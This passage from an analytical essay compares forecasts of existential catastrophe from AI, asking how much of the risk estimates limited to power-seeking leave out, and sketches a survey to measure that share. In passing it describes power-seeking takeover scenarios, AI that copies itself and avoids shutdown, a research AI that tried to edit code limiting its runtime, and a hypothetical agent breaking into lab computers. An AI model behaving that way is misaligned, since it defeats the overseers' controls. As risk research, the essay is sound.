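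Here again, the outcome was narrower than Carlsmith's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the forecasters counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", with annual world output below $1 trillion or a population below one million for at least a million years. A large and prosperous population that had permanently lost control to machines wouldn't count. When they considered a somewhat less extreme outcome, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, about eight times the sceptics' median for extinction or collapse.

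The study also included separate forecasts for three mutually exclusive ways that AI could lead to human extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system intends it | 12% | 0.02% |
| An AI system causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

If misuse is excluded, unintentional extinction makes up 20% of the concerned group's risk and a third of the sceptics'. If estimates that count only power-seeking systems omit these shares, accepting Carlsmith's 5.1% and the concerned group's division would give a total of about 6.4%. In the formula for total risk, *q* would be about 1.3% in every other ending. Accepting the superforecasters' 1% and the sceptics' division would give a total of 1.5% and a *q* of about 0.5%.

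An unintentional catastrophe may still involve power-seeking. A system could take over the world's industry in pursuit of some goal and make the air unbreathable as a side effect. Carlsmith would count this catastrophe even though the system didn't intend to kill anyone. An intentional catastrophe could also happen without power-seeking. For example, a military system could deliberately kill everyone with weapons it already controlled because a badly specified objective favoured that result.

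The side-effect case is much closer to the usual arguments about power-seeking AI, so the figures for unintentional extinction probably overstate the share of risk that estimates limited to power-seeking omit. The size of the overstatement depends on whether the forecasters counted foreseen side effects as intentional. They might also have disagreed about how to classify the research agent that knowingly runs a dangerous experiment, since it accepts the risk of killing people without meaning to kill them.

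With only 11 people in each group, a few different answers could also change the shares substantially. The organisers chose the groups for their disagreement, so neither represents experts or forecasters in general. Still, these are the most relevant figures available, and they give some support to the view that accidents make up a minority of the risk, but not a negligible one.

The study also supports the explanation of Good Judgment's 6%. Participants forecast a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in well-being. The sceptics gave these a 7.6% chance before 2100 and another 12% in the following century. The concerned group gave them 35% before 2100 and another 3% in the following century. Extending the deadline by a century therefore raises sceptics' estimates a lot and those of people who expect the danger soon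 only a little, much as it did in the tournament.

Evidence about power-seeking could quickly change what share of the sceptics' risk estimate a count of only power-seeking systems would omit. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Most of the increase would presumably come from systems that use those abilities to gain or keep power, so accidents would make up a smaller share of the total even if the sceptics thought them just as likely as before.

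*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios, one of which was deliberate misuse, and "other". Among the 75 who replied, the median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents would have used "other" for any reckless accident they thought fit none of the five, but also for any unlisted kind of takeover, so the 20% is not a figure for accidents.

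In a survey of language-processing researchers, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their comments suggested that they interpreted this statement in very different ways. Some had in mind systems that launch weapons because they fail in unfamiliar conditions, almost exactly the kind of accident that Carlsmith leaves out. The 36% is the share of researchers who found such a catastrophe plausible, and someone can find an event plausible while giving it a probability of 1%.

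The Forecasting Research Institute's other work on AI also doesn't separate power-seeking from other causes of catastrophe. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, it looked for nearer-term questions whose answers would help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, again without limiting the cause to power-seeking. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's more recent regular panel of AI scientists, economists and forecasters. The survey covered the arrival of AGI, AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, and its effects on abilities such as solving problems and making difficult decisions. The AGI forecasts could help someone revise premise 1, but they don't bear on how an AI catastrophe would come about.

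The table compares the main estimates.

| Who answered | Deadline | Cause | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 2070 | Misaligned power-seeking by APS systems | Existential catastrophe | 5% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 2070 | The same | The same | 1% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | Loss of control of AGI | Extinction or drastically reduced potential | 6% |
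| Tournament superforecasters; AI experts | 2100 | AI | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13%; 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters; AI experts | 2100 | AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38%; 3% |
| Sceptics; concerned group | 2100 | AI | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12%; 20% |

### Later arguments with several steps

Some later writers also use a multi-step argument, but with different steps. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the narrower article that replaced its general one, makes five claims: people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals; those systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity; they could succeed, which would be an existential catastrophe; people might build them without enough safeguards; and work on the problem is neglected and tractable. The last claim is about whether to work on the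 risk, not how large it is, and 80,000 Hours doesn't give the claims probabilities that could be multiplied together.

As its title makes clear, this argument also covers only power-seeking AI, and 80,000 Hours tells readers that it discusses other major risks from AI elsewhere. The article is less careful with other people's estimates. Under a heading about the likelihood of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, it lists the tournament's extinction forecasts and a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from AI, though neither figure was limited to power-seeking.

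An example from 80,000 Hours shows how much depends on reading "power-seeking" broadly. An AI system built to do scientific research tried to edit the code that limited how long it could run. 80,000 Hours treats this as an attempt to gain more resources than the system was allotted. It could equally be a small case of recklessness, with the system trying to remove a safeguard because it was in the way of the task.

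Froolow's uncertainty analysis stays closer to Carlsmith, keeping his six premises but replacing each single credence with a range of possible values. This may change the estimate considerably, but the estimate still excludes accidents, because every value in the range is a credence about APS systems seeking power. Very high results reflect greater pessimism about those systems and do not account for other catastrophes.

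In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead analyse an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions power-seeking, so an extremely powerful agent that destroyed humanity by accident would satisfy both, although a weaker agent that did the same would not.

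An estimate that defines the catastrophe broadly can still leave out systems that don't seek power if it is based on stories of how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so. An estimator who assigns a probability to each of these stories and treats the remainder as the risk could easily underestimate it. For example, disabling every system with the goal of destroying humanity would not stop a system with the goal of curing a disease from releasing a pathogen by mistake. The probability of each story should therefore include only the cases in which humanity also survives such accidents.

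### A survey that would measure the omitted share

A better survey could be quite short. Each person would answer two questions about the same outcome and deadline:

1. How likely is it that unintended AI behaviour will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070?
2. If it does, how likely is it that an AI system's efforts to gain or keep power will have done the decisive damage?

A person's omitted share would be one minus their second answer. Someone who answered 6% for the risk of catastrophe and 80% for power-seeking's share of that risk would have an omitted share of 20%. Their 6% would consist of 4.8% for power-seeking and 1.2% for everything else. The organisers would ask about human misuse separately.

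The same people need to answer both questions because individual estimates differ so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. If the organisers gave the narrow question to one group and the wide question to another, a few people like these could easily hide the effect of the wording. Asking for a share of the total risk also avoids some of the difficulty with very small probabilities. Karger warns in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit those reliably. A forecaster who can't tell 0.01% from 0.1% might still have a reasonable view about whether accidents are a tenth of the risk or half of it.

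The organisers should calculate the share of risk that each person's power-seeking estimate omits, then take the median of those shares. Suppose three people put the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the probability of an accidental one at 1%, 1% and 5%. The omitted shares are 50%, 9% and 20%, so the median is 20%. Dividing the median for accidents by the sum of the two medians would instead give 9%. The published medians from the study of sceptics and concerned experts allow only the second calculation.

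The definitions would need more care than the questions. Before answering, people could decide whether a few example cases count as power-seeking, such as an agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers to finish an experiment and leaves when told to. The organisers could then see who reads power-seeking broadly and who reads it narrowly, or tell everyone to use the same reading. They would also need a rule for mixed cases, such as when an accident weakens society and a power-seeking system then takes over. A further question could divide the remaining risk between agents that disregard a danger and agents that misjudge it.

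People may give a possibility more weight just because someone has mentioned it. To check for this, the organisers could ask a random half of the participants for the total before describing any accidents, and the other half afterwards. If the second half gave much higher totals, either the descriptions had reminded them of a real danger or the format had inflated their answers. Their written reasons might help show which.

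It would also help to ask participants about accidents in particular outcomes of Carlsmith's model. The most informative outcome is probably the one in which people want APS systems and PS-aligned ones turn out not to be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Participants could estimate the chance of a fatal accident in that case and say whether they expect developers to have made AI systems careful in general or only to have stopped them from seeking power.
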